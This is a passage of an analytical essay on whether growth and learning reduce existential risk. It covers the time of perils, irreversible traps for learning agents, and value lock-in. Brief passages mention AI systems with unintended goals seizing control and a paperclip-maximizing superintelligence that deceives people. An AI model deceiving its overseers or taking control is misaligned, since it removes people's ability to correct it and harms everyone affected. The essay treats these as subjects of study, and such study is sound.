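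Speed also matters less if the danger comes from discovering a technology rather than from living with it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the danger of living with a technology state hazard and the danger of developing a new one step hazard. State hazard builds up with time, while step hazard depends on how far technology advances, however long that takes. A reader of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* compared the problem to walking or running through rain. Running keeps you drier when rain is falling, but if the drops hung still in the air, you would hit the same number at any speed.

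In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they acknowledge that experiments may be more dangerous when many happen at once. In that case growth can be too fast, but the safest rate is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

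Suppose that at today's pace, the next stretch of progress carries a cumulative risk of 0.20 from existing technology and 0.05 from new experiments, or 0.25 in total. Doubling the pace halves the risk from existing technology to 0.10. If it also doubles the risk from experiments to 0.10, the total falls to 0.20. Doubling the pace again changes the two risks to 0.05 and 0.20, which brings the total back to 0.25. The newsletter's conclusion that people escape risk by speeding up progress is therefore true only up to the pace with the lowest total risk.

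Delay can also save lives if people use the time to learn how to be safe. Gan models an AI laboratory with a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control if it develops its systems at full speed. The chance drops to 8% if the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same path of development while using its spare computing power for more safety research. These figures rest on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. But the model shows why the growth of knowledge in general may matter less than which kind grows first.

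### Whether the danger is temporary

A civilization can last forever only if its most dangerous period ends. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many civilizations might go through a "time of perils", when science gives them the power to destroy themselves. He thought some would learn to limit that power and others would perish. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the hypothesis that humanity is in such a period. On this view, the risk of extinction or equally permanent ruin will stay high for several centuries and then become low if we survive.

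Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with him that its supporters had mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and they offer their model as one.

The hypothesis matters because some estimates of present risk are very high. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by then. Both figures are informed guesses. If the risk is 20% a century and never falls, humanity will survive about four more centuries on average. If the risk does eventually fall, the chance of surviving until then is 64% if it takes two centuries, 11% if it takes ten, and about 1% if it takes twenty.

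Even if the hypothesis is true, we have a chance of surviving forever only if the risk keeps falling. If it falls to 0.1% a century and stays there, a civilization that reaches safety will still end eventually, after another 100,000 years on average.

The historical record is somewhat encouraging. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. But the decline owed more to treaties and the end of the Cold War than to rising wealth, and the remaining warheads could still kill an enormous number of people. Rich countries have also cleaned up much of their smoke and sewage, as the Kuznets curve suggests. But the victims of that pollution lived nearby and could vote, and the damage was slow enough for people to correct their mistakes.

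If civilization survives, people may later conclude that its survival was inevitable, even if it was unlikely. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the hazard rate will start at 0.1% a year and halve every century, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 0.1%. The chance of surviving forever is then about 9%. Yet anyone alive after 10,000 years could be more than 99.9% sure that the hazard rate had been falling all along.

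Settling other planets might make a civilization safer even if no single planet becomes safer. Suppose each settlement has a 0.1% chance of dying out every year and a 0.2% chance of founding another. If their fates are independent, the descendants of a single settlement have a 50% chance of lasting forever, and those of ten settlements have a 99.9% chance, because settlements tend to multiply faster than they die out. This is the best mathematical case for long-run survival, but it depends heavily on the settlements' fates being independent. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that settling space would help much against the most worrying dangers, such as engineered diseases and hostile AI, which could spread from one planet to another.

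### The missing planner

Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks, objected that Aschenbrenner's early draft treats the world's safety policy as the decision of a single rational planner. In his view this assumes away most of the problem. Governments build nuclear weapons because they fear one another, but a planner acting for all humanity would have nobody to deter and so no reason to build them.

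Leigh explains the difficulty in terms of public goods. If one country makes the world safer, every country benefits, so each hopes the others will pay. Suppose a way of detecting new diseases costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country that receives 5% of the benefit would lose $5 billion by paying for it alone, even though the world would gain $90 billion. Future generations would benefit too, but they can't contribute.

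Competition can increase the risk of disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms racing to build an AI with general human abilities, each dividing its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, they spend more on speed and less on safety, and disaster becomes more likely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results assume good policy, and they cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. But they think slowing technology would reduce the total risk only if policy failed severely and for a long time. The length of the failure matters. If the hazard rate started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be 87%. If it stayed at 0.1% for 500 years before starting to halve, the chance would be 53%, and if it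 never started to fall, the chance would be zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Growiec and Prettner, considers a still worse case, in which the hazard rate keeps rising slowly as consumption grows.

Governments have sometimes cooperated against a shared danger, as they did to eradicate smallpox. That campaign cost little and threatened nobody's military position. Agreements to give up powerful weapons are harder to reach, and a single government that cheats may gain a great deal.

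### Discoveries that make destruction easy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. We have not drawn one yet, but if we did, we could not easily unlearn the discovery.

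Bostrom's main example is a version of history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industry to produce. But physicists in the early 1930s could not rule out that someone could build a bomb at home from common materials. If that had been possible, civilization could hardly have survived, however peaceful most people were.

If each person able to destroy civilization has a one in a million chance of doing so each year, and 100 people have the ability, the risk is about 0.01% a year. If 100,000 people have it, the risk is about 10% a year, and civilization has less than a 1% chance of lasting 50 years. Better education and kinder values would reduce the number of people who wanted to destroy it, but they would have to reach almost everyone.

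So far, attackers' lack of ability has probably protected us. Leigh cites a study that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. They killed nine people in total, though some of the attackers wanted to kill far more. He also notes that researchers spent about $100,000 to assemble horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they ordered. Starting a pandemic that could end civilization is still much harder than making a virus in a well-equipped laboratory, and the failed attacks are evidence of that difficulty. But they are weak evidence about what will be possible after another century of biology.

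Discoveries can also make old dangers less serious, as vaccines do. Deutsch could reasonably say that there is a defence against every black ball if people know enough. But they would have to find it in time, and people don't choose the order in which they discover things. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, but he doesn't claim to know that it contains one.

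If each new invention has the same small chance of being a technology that destroys civilization by default, a civilization that keeps inventing will eventually discover one. It can last forever only if that chance falls fast enough with each invention, or if it becomes able to survive such technologies. Bostrom suggests that surviving them might require governments to watch everyone closely enough to stop a single person from using a dangerous technology, and to cooperate closely enough to stop each other from using one. These powers could prevent extinction, but they might also make whoever held them impossible to remove.

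## Mistakes that cannot be undone: traps and lock-in

The coin learner in the earlier examples could watch any number of tosses, and a wrong guess did it no harm. People cannot study every question so safely. Someone who finds an unfamiliar mushroom, and has nobody to ask, can learn whether it is edible only by eating it. If it is a death cap, eating it can kill them before they can use what they learned.

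A trap is a state that a learner can enter through a mistaken or exploratory action and then can never, or almost never, leave. Extinction is the obvious trap for a civilization. A bad government that nobody could ever remove would be another.

### The assumption that every error is recoverable

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies agents, usually programs, that learn by acting and receiving rewards. Most theorems showing that such an agent ends up acting as well as possible assume that the world is ergodic. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains that in an ergodic world, an agent can eventually reach any state from any other by choosing suitable actions. It can learn simply by favouring whatever it has tried least, because it can always get back from wherever that leads. But the paper points out that most physical systems would break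 before they had explored very much.

The model of good and bad centuries is ergodic until we add the risk of extinction. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) also considers a weaker assumption, that the process can finally settle in only one group of states. This assumption doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a world where extinction is inevitable also satisfies it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why theorists need some assumption of this kind. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One brings high rewards forever and the other low rewards forever, and nothing the agent can observe reveals which is which. However it chooses, there is a version of this problem in which it has at least a 50% chance of getting low rewards forever. Unlimited time doesn't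 help, because the agent only gets to choose once.

People can often learn about a danger without facing it, by testing drugs on animals, putting model aircraft in wind tunnels and calculating the yields of bombs. This works as long as the test or calculation resembles the real thing. In 1954 American physicists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. The mistake was survivable, but their safe way of learning about the bomb had failed on an assumption nobody had tested.

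### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens to a thorough learner when some errors are final. They considered agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the agent's prospects approach the best available from its current position, with probability one. They proved that, under one assumption about the real world, such an agent will with probability one either be destroyed or lose the ability to be destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because removing every means of self-destruction would also remove a great many other abilities. Even a pen is such a means, as they note mental hospitals recognize.

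To prove this, suppose the agent has jumped off the same cliff n times, survived, and resolved never to do it again. There is a conceivable world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which jump n + 1 brings the highest possible reward forever. A computer could calculate that world's probabilities, so the agent has to do well there too. It can't tell that world from its own without jumping, so it must jump again. The same reasoning applies to every plan that a computer could carry out, so in any situation that keeps recurring, the agent tries every such plan infinitely often.

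The second step is to multiply the chances of surviving each attempt. If every attempt at one of those plans carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and it keeps falling towards zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself.

The assumption is that the real world contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that brings almost the highest possible reward from some point on. An agent in a heaven could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that every asymptotically optimal agent designed so far meets the same fate even without this assumption.

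The theorem applies only to agents that insist on doing well in every conceivable world, so it does not imply that curious civilizations die. One co-author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although he could not rule it out and might have been missing something wonderful. An agent of the kind the theorem describes would have to jump, but no sensible person insists on doing well in every conceivable world.

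But a sensible person gives up the guarantee. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives half a point. Another gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and a full point from then on. At first, the agent thinks the date is as likely to come as not. If the second action still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will has dropped to about 1 in 103, and an agent that cares mainly about the near future will never try it again. If the date happens to be step 101, that agent will forever get half the points it could have had, even though it made no error of reasoning.

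### How often to take a risk

An agent can explore less and less without ever stopping. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) notes that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t still explores infinitely often. It explores only about 14 times in its first million steps, so the share of time it spends exploring shrinks to zero and its average performance can look almost perfect.

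If each experiment carries a 10% risk of ruin, the agent has about a 24% chance of lasting a million steps and a 6% chance of lasting a trillion. Its chance of survival falls slowly but approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

If the agent instead explores with probability 1/t², it has about an 84% chance of surviving forever. But it runs only about 1.6 experiments in total on average, and has a 50% chance of running none after the first step. The earlier coin learner needed hundreds of tosses to overcome its initial doubts, so this agent will probably never find out whether the alternative is any good.

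Some discoveries require even more exploration. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes an agent that can reach the best state only by taking several unpromising steps in a row. If it needs four such steps and takes each with probability 1/t at time t, the chance of taking all four is about 1/t⁴. The sum of these chances over all time is finite, so the agent may visit the best state a few times, underestimate it and never return. To be sure that it keeps returning, it would have to explore far more often, and so run the 10% risk far more often.

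The two aims are compatible if experiments become safer. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and the risk per experiment also falls, to 10% divided by t. Its chance of surviving forever is again 84%, but now it makes unlimited experiments. To achieve this, it needs to recognize dangerous experiments before trying them, and to get better at this quickly. A civilization that learned a great deal but did not get better at recognizing such dangers would still be ruined in the end.

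Asymptotic optimality does not penalize an agent for falling into a trap, because it compares the agent's prospects with the best that anyone could do from the same position. A trapped agent has no better option left, so it counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues object to counting an agent that enters Hell as a success. The same objection applies to any argument that people will eventually do as well as their circumstances allow, because that could be true of the last survivors of a nuclear war.

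### Learning from someone who knows the dangers

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more by watching. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

The test of Mentee used a grid of 100 squares, some with rewards and some with traps that gave a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in only about 7% of steps.

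Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor. Mentee can also enter a trap while doing what it thinks best, if it draws the wrong lesson from what it has seen. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn if nothing were at stake, and advice about one situation is roughly right for similar ones, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's even as the agent asks less often. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to agents that also want high rewards.

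Cohen and colleagues compare all this to how parents arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake might break an arm but not a neck. Nobody does this for humanity as a whole. The nearest substitute is for separate societies to learn from each other's mistakes. Around 1960 many countries allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, while an American official, Frances Kelsey, held up its approval and asked for more evidence. The United States was largely spared because the harm became clear in other countries before the drug was approved there. This protection depends on some societies holding back and on mistakes staying local.

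### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

A learner can also get stuck merely because it fears a disaster. Imagine a village that has always planted the same crop. The villagers think there is a 60% chance that planting anything else would bring down a curse and ruin every later harvest. In fact there is no curse, and another crop would double the harvest. If they switched, they would expect 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, of their present harvest, so they keep planting the old crop. Its harvests would be the same whether or not the curse existed, so the villagers never revise their 60% estimate.

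Like the barometer watcher, these villagers forecast well and are wrong only about what would happen if they acted differently. Their mistake does not come from ruling out the truth, because they give it a 40% chance and update correctly.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved a general version of this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any policy a computer could follow, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives some weight to every computable world but a great deal to one in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. An ideal Bayesian agent with this prior follows the policy unless its prospects are already very poor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a subtler trap for agents that treat their own actions as evidence about the world. Such an agent may believe that departing from the policy would be strong evidence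 that it lives in a bad world, much as a believer might take their own sin as a sign that they are already damned. Random exploration could free an agent from either trap, but according to the paper it might also incapacitate the agent.

One sceptic with a flowerpot could free the village from its belief, so a belief like this lasts only while almost everyone obeys it or nobody hears from those who don't. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of human writing, may make such conformity more common. The models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and learn again from what those users write. The paper presents a mathematical model in which this loop leads a population to settle on a falsehood, along with some real-world evidence that the loop reinforces users' beliefs. That evidence covers a few years at most, so it can't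 show that the effect is permanent. The paper also leaves open how far deliberate exploration would counteract it.

### How a society could fix its own future

Lock-in occurs when a society's values, beliefs or institutions become fixed, so that later learning can no longer change them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers the term in his title, which he uses for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise but last for a large part of civilization's lifetime. His reason is that rulers who can change their minds but never do would have much the same effect as rulers who can't.

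Even if nothing in politics has ever lasted, something still could. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Friction stops the ball, so the comparison needs something that could stop political change. MacAskill argues that new technology could do this by removing most of the things that have brought regimes and ideas to an end.

Rulers die, and their successors often disagree with them. After Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet government released most of the prisoners in his labour camps. Within a decade of Mao's death in 1976, China had broken up its collective farms. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind to a computer and staff the government, police and army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a ruler in power.

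Even mortal rulers might be able to choose what the next generation wants. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers would design their preferences, and he thinks parents might eventually be able to design their children's preferences too. A dictator would then hardly need police, because the citizens would sincerely approve of him. Well-meaning parents could also cause lock-in. If new generations correct the moral errors of old ones, parents who passed on their values perfectly would end this correction.

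People might also modify themselves. A zealot could choose to become certain of a religion, or a party member could choose permanent loyalty to prove their commitment. They would then be like the learner who stays certain that a coin is fair no matter how many times it lands heads. Few people are that certain of anything now, but this technology would let them become so.

MacAskill's remaining mechanisms would reduce the outside shocks that could disrupt a society. A society that had already invented nearly everything possible would face few surprises from new technology. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Without a world government, borders could still become fixed if defence became much easier than attack. He thinks this might happen between stars, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

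Bryan Caplan identified two of the same dangers twenty years earlier on Econlib (2005). He argued that totalitarian states last only if they solve the problem of succession. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn about them or fall behind, and learning about them weakens the leaders' faith in the system. He therefore most feared technology that made succession easier, and movement towards world government.

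### Whether machines could preserve a constitution

MacAskill relies heavily on an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly any intellectual work people can. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals without loss, and to build institutions that pursue them faithfully. They think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it.

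Laws have to cover cases that the people who wrote them never thought of, and each new interpretation can change what the laws mean. An institution run by AGI could keep an exact copy of the original system and restart it to consult it whenever a hard case came up. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

The restarted system might still change its mind as it learned about the new case. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest asking many copies with slightly different experiences and following the majority. If each of 101 copies independently had a 10% chance of departing from the original values, the chance that most of them would depart is less than one in a billion billion. But this is Condorcet's jury theorem again, and it has the same weakness, because an argument or experience that sways one copy will probably sway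 others. Finnveden and colleagues recognize this, and add that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from anything that might change their values, if necessary by stopping philosophy, though a society that did this would be giving up learning to make itself permanent.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build one. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that lock-in could happen even if this problem is never solved, because AI systems with unintended goals might take control themselves.

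MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin well before the technology is complete. A government that secured its power for ten years could use that time to secure it for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government could last forever depends on how its risk of losing power changes from stage to stage. If the risk is 20% at every stage, the government is certain to fall eventually, but has about an 11% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the risk halves at each stage, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the government has about a 65% chance of never falling.

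History shows that people do try to lock in the future. MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. In another of his examples, Mary I of England burned Protestants, but a few years later her half-sister Elizabeth was fining people who stayed away from Anglican services. Persecutors have sometimes destroyed a rival belief for good, but they have been much less successful at making their own permanent. MacAskill personally estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be. His estimate depends on AGI arriving and leading to very rapid technological change.

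### Hanson's reply

The American economist Robin Hanson disputes that immortality brings stability in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Computer software doesn't age either, yet programmers keep having to replace it. To fix values forever, a single power would have to both keep its own values stable and take over the world, and Hanson doubts that either is likely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years, which is a limit on lock-in, though not a reassuring one.

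*Will World Government Rot?*, from the blog Overcoming Bias, describes how this decay happens. As programmers add features, separate parts of a program come to depend on each other. Each change then requires many others, until starting again is easier than changing the program. Legal systems grow tangled in the same way. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

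This is good evidence that large organizations are hard to preserve. It is weaker evidence about an institution that can restart its original staff, since no past empire could do that. When a firm declines, others take its customers, and when Rome fell, other societies carried on. But a world government that decayed would have no outside rival to replace it, and could stay in power while getting steadily worse at everything except suppressing opponents. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, takes an intermediate view. He thinks future agents will have strong reasons to preserve their goals but will find it very difficult, and that values may drift a long way before anyone manages to lock them in.

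Hanson had worried that a world government might decay, but in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* he later admits he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. In Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* he argues that weak government may have helped cultures adapt in the past because it left them exposed to competition. Better government could let cultures drift further into dysfunction before anything corrected them, though he expects the resulting variety to be useful in the long run.

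If Hanson is right that values always drift, permanent tyranny is unlikely. But a society whose values change at random, rather than through learning, will leave a good condition as readily as a bad one, so his reply doesn't support the claim that a good outcome would last.

### Two absorbing states

Suppose a society will eventually lock in either a good condition or a bad one. In each century it has a 2% chance of entering the good one and a 1% chance of entering the bad one, and otherwise it stays undecided. The chance that it ends well is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. After 100 centuries it has about a 63% chance of being in the good condition, a 32% chance of being in the bad one and a 5% chance of still being undecided, so more time can affect the outcome only in that remaining 5% of cases.

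Faster change does not improve the odds of ending well if it raises both chances in proportion. If they doubled to 4% and 2%, the society would settle sooner but still have a two in three chance of ending well. It does better if it learns to avoid the bad condition in particular. If the 1% risk halved every century while the 2% chance stayed the same, its chance of ending well would be about 98%. That chance reaches 100% only if there is no risk of entering the bad condition in any century, including the first.

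Hanson would say that neither condition is really permanent. If the society has a 0.1% chance per century of leaving either condition and becoming undecided again, it spends about 65% of its centuries in the good condition and 32% in the bad one, and never settles in either. If the chance of leaving the bad condition is ten times as high, the good share rises to 91%. If the society can leave only the bad condition, it is certain to end up in the good one permanently.

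So the optimist needs a reason why bad arrangements should be easier to escape than good ones. A fairly good one is that punishing critics keeps bad governments ignorant, which has helped to bring them down in the past through lost wars, famines and revolts. But the technologies MacAskill describes would protect bad governments from these shocks. Free societies are also vulnerable because they let people argue against freedom and vote for its opponents. In March 1933 the German parliament, with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding and Nazi stormtroopers in the hall, voted to let Hitler make laws without it.

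### Fixing only the openness to correction

A lasting good outcome is also a kind of lock-in, and people disagree about which values should be locked in. One answer is to lock in no particular values, only the conditions that let people discover and correct mistakes, such as free speech, peaceful ways to remove rulers, and a ban on irreversible decisions. West Germany attempted something like this in 1949. Its constitution allows amendments but forbids any that would affect certain basic principles, including human dignity and democracy.

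Somebody still has to decide whether a proposal breaks these rules. The judges' mistakes are locked in if nobody can overrule them, but if somebody can, the openness is not fixed. In Germany, a constitutional court decides. Politicians choose its judges, who serve for twelve years, so its views can change over time. This is probably wise, but it means that the protection, though strong, is not permanent.

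The rules also need enforcement. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox": people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He hopes humanity might first make itself safe, then spend centuries debating what makes a good society before doing anything irreversible. Hanson answers that any power strong enough to prevent irreversible choices for that long could also impose a lock-in of its own, and that MacAskill overlooks this danger. MacAskill's later essay does acknowledge that a commitment to a few minimal moral norms could grow into a much fuller lock-in.

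A ban on irreversible decisions is hard to design. The 2012 paper on safe exploration proposes a method that lets a machine explore only where it is confident it can return. Finding every policy that meets this condition is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in general, so the machine has to settle for a smaller set and may miss the best policy. A society faces the same problem and knows much less about what it can undo. Refusing to act can also be irreversible. People may die while their government debates a vaccine, and a country that delays settling space may find that a rival has taken it.

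Still, a society can improve its chances without perfect openness. In the example with two absorbing states, rules that cut the risk of a bad lock-in from 1% to 0.25% a century would raise the chance of ending well from 67% to 89%, as long as the chance of a good lock-in stayed at 2% a century. That condition assumes that people who are free to correct their values will tend to choose better ones.

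## Whether better understanding brings better aims

Knowing how things are is different from wanting what is good. A doctor and a poisoner may know the same facts about a drug, and learning more about it will help the doctor cure more people and the poisoner kill more. Condorcet believed that an unbreakable chain connects truth and virtue. If he was wrong, people could learn nearly everything there is to know and only become better at doing harm.

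Learning changes many aims. Someone who wants a medicine only because they think it will cure them stops wanting it when they find out that it doesn't work. Philosophers would call getting the medicine an instrumental aim, meaning one wanted for the sake of something else. A final aim is wanted for its own sake, such as a parent's wish for a child to be happy. Hardly anyone doubts that learning corrects instrumental aims, so the dispute is about final ones.

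### Reasoning towards the good

The simplest argument that learning improves final aims starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. It adds that moral beliefs motivate, so anyone who sincerely believes cruelty is wrong is at least somewhat less inclined to be cruel. If both claims are right, people who reason better should discover more moral truths, much as they discover truths in mathematics, and come to want what is good. But the motivation also has to be strong enough to outweigh other motives, and it often isn't, as when people who sincerely believe that lying is wrong still lie.

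The philosopher Michael Smith gave a more careful argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In his account, you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. Roughly, that version of you would have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and have made your desires fit together. Someone might want their relatives, neighbours and colleagues to be treated fairly but not care about foreigners. A general desire for fairness would unify these separate desires and also cover foreigners.

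Smith claims that such reasons exist only if all fully rational creatures would end up with the same desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that Smith doesn't adequately justify either claim. The fairness example shows part of the difficulty, because a desire for fairness among people one knows would unify the same desires equally well but leave foreigners out.

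Smith's account is also fragile because it requires unanimity. The philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined a successful criminal who is loyal to his gang and sees no reason not to hurt outsiders. If such a man could be fully rational, on Smith's account we should doubt that there are any moral facts. Smith answered that the criminal is intellectually arrogant because he ignores everyone who disagrees with him. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this answer is inadequate. A criminal could listen carefully to everyone's arguments and still not care about strangers.

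In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith writes that his earlier account of how to criticize people's intrinsic desires was wrong. He now looks for a better one in the nature of agency. If some desires are part of being an agent, every agent would share them, whatever else it wanted. The hard part is showing that these desires include concern for others, not just a concern to keep one's own plans on track.

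The philosopher Derek Parfit defended moral realism in *On What Matters* (2011), which a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes as an extended argument that moral progress is possible. Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles. Kantians look for principles everyone could rationally will, consequentialists for those that would make things go best, and contractualists for those nobody could reasonably reject. Baumann's *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (2018) objects that the theories would still give different explanations of why an act is wrong. For practical purposes, though, agreement about which acts are wrong might be enough.

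Parfit also claimed that nearly everyone would reach similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. This is hard to test, because a defender can always blame a lasting disagreement on some undetected distortion. Agreement in moral beliefs might also leave people's aims unchanged, because on Parfit's view we can have a reason to do something even if no amount of reflection would make us want to do it.

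### Consistent villains

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. He thought we can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but that it does not determine what we want. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

In his best-known reply, from 1984, Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad as on any other day and that he will be the one who suffers it. Most people find this preference irrational, although he has made no mistake about the facts. If they are right, some final aims are irrational.

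The American philosopher Sharon Street defended the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes, he might feel the pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and his preference no longer seems so strange. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that this changes the example, since pain that doesn't trouble him is hardly the same experience. To restore the example, suppose a machine gives him a choice: intense suffering on Tuesday, while he believes that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would seem as irrational as ever.

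This is a good reply to Street, but it supports convergence less than it seems to. It supports the view that the man is making a mistake, but the example stipulates that he already knows all the relevant facts and reasons correctly from them, so more intelligence of the ordinary kind would not obviously correct him. A realist can say that the man lacks wisdom, meaning the ability to recognise what matters, but then has to explain why wisdom should grow along with knowledge of physics or economics.

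Street thinks that people's reasons depend on the values they happen to start with. She accepts that there could be a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to torture people, and that his values would give him every reason to do so. Other consistent eccentrics might devote their lives to counting blades of grass or clasping their hands. Street adds that if there were a moral truth independent of everyone's values, we would have little reason to think that we, rather than Caligula or the grass-counter, had found it.

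She compares our position to holding one ticket in a large lottery. If there were 1,000 consistent sets of values, each equally likely to be correct, ours would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A realist can reply that we have no reason to give them all equal odds. We know that lottery tickets have equal odds, but nobody has shown that torture for fun is as likely to be good as kindness. The reply seems fair to me when applied to our own beliefs, but it gives Caligula no reason to change his, because he would give high odds to his values too.

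### Whether goals vary freely with intelligence

The orthogonality thesis extends Hume's view to all possible minds, including artificial ones. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips. To argue that such a machine is possible, Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way, so its goal need not limit its intelligence.

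This argument is convincing about what is possible, but less informative about what is likely, or about whether a mind that began with such a goal would keep it. Aaronson points out that the machine would presumably master human moral philosophy, if only to deceive people, yet never use what it learned to question its own goal. He accepts that this could happen but denies that it is obvious. He argues that intelligence and decency go together, citing as evidence that the professors who supported the Nazis were mostly second-rate, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, supported Hitler years before he came to power.

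Another argument for orthogonality is that intelligent agents will protect the goals they have. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would foresee the killings and opposes them now. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks this example avoids the real question. He asks us to imagine a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi should take this pill, because refusing would mean trusting something more than the power to think.

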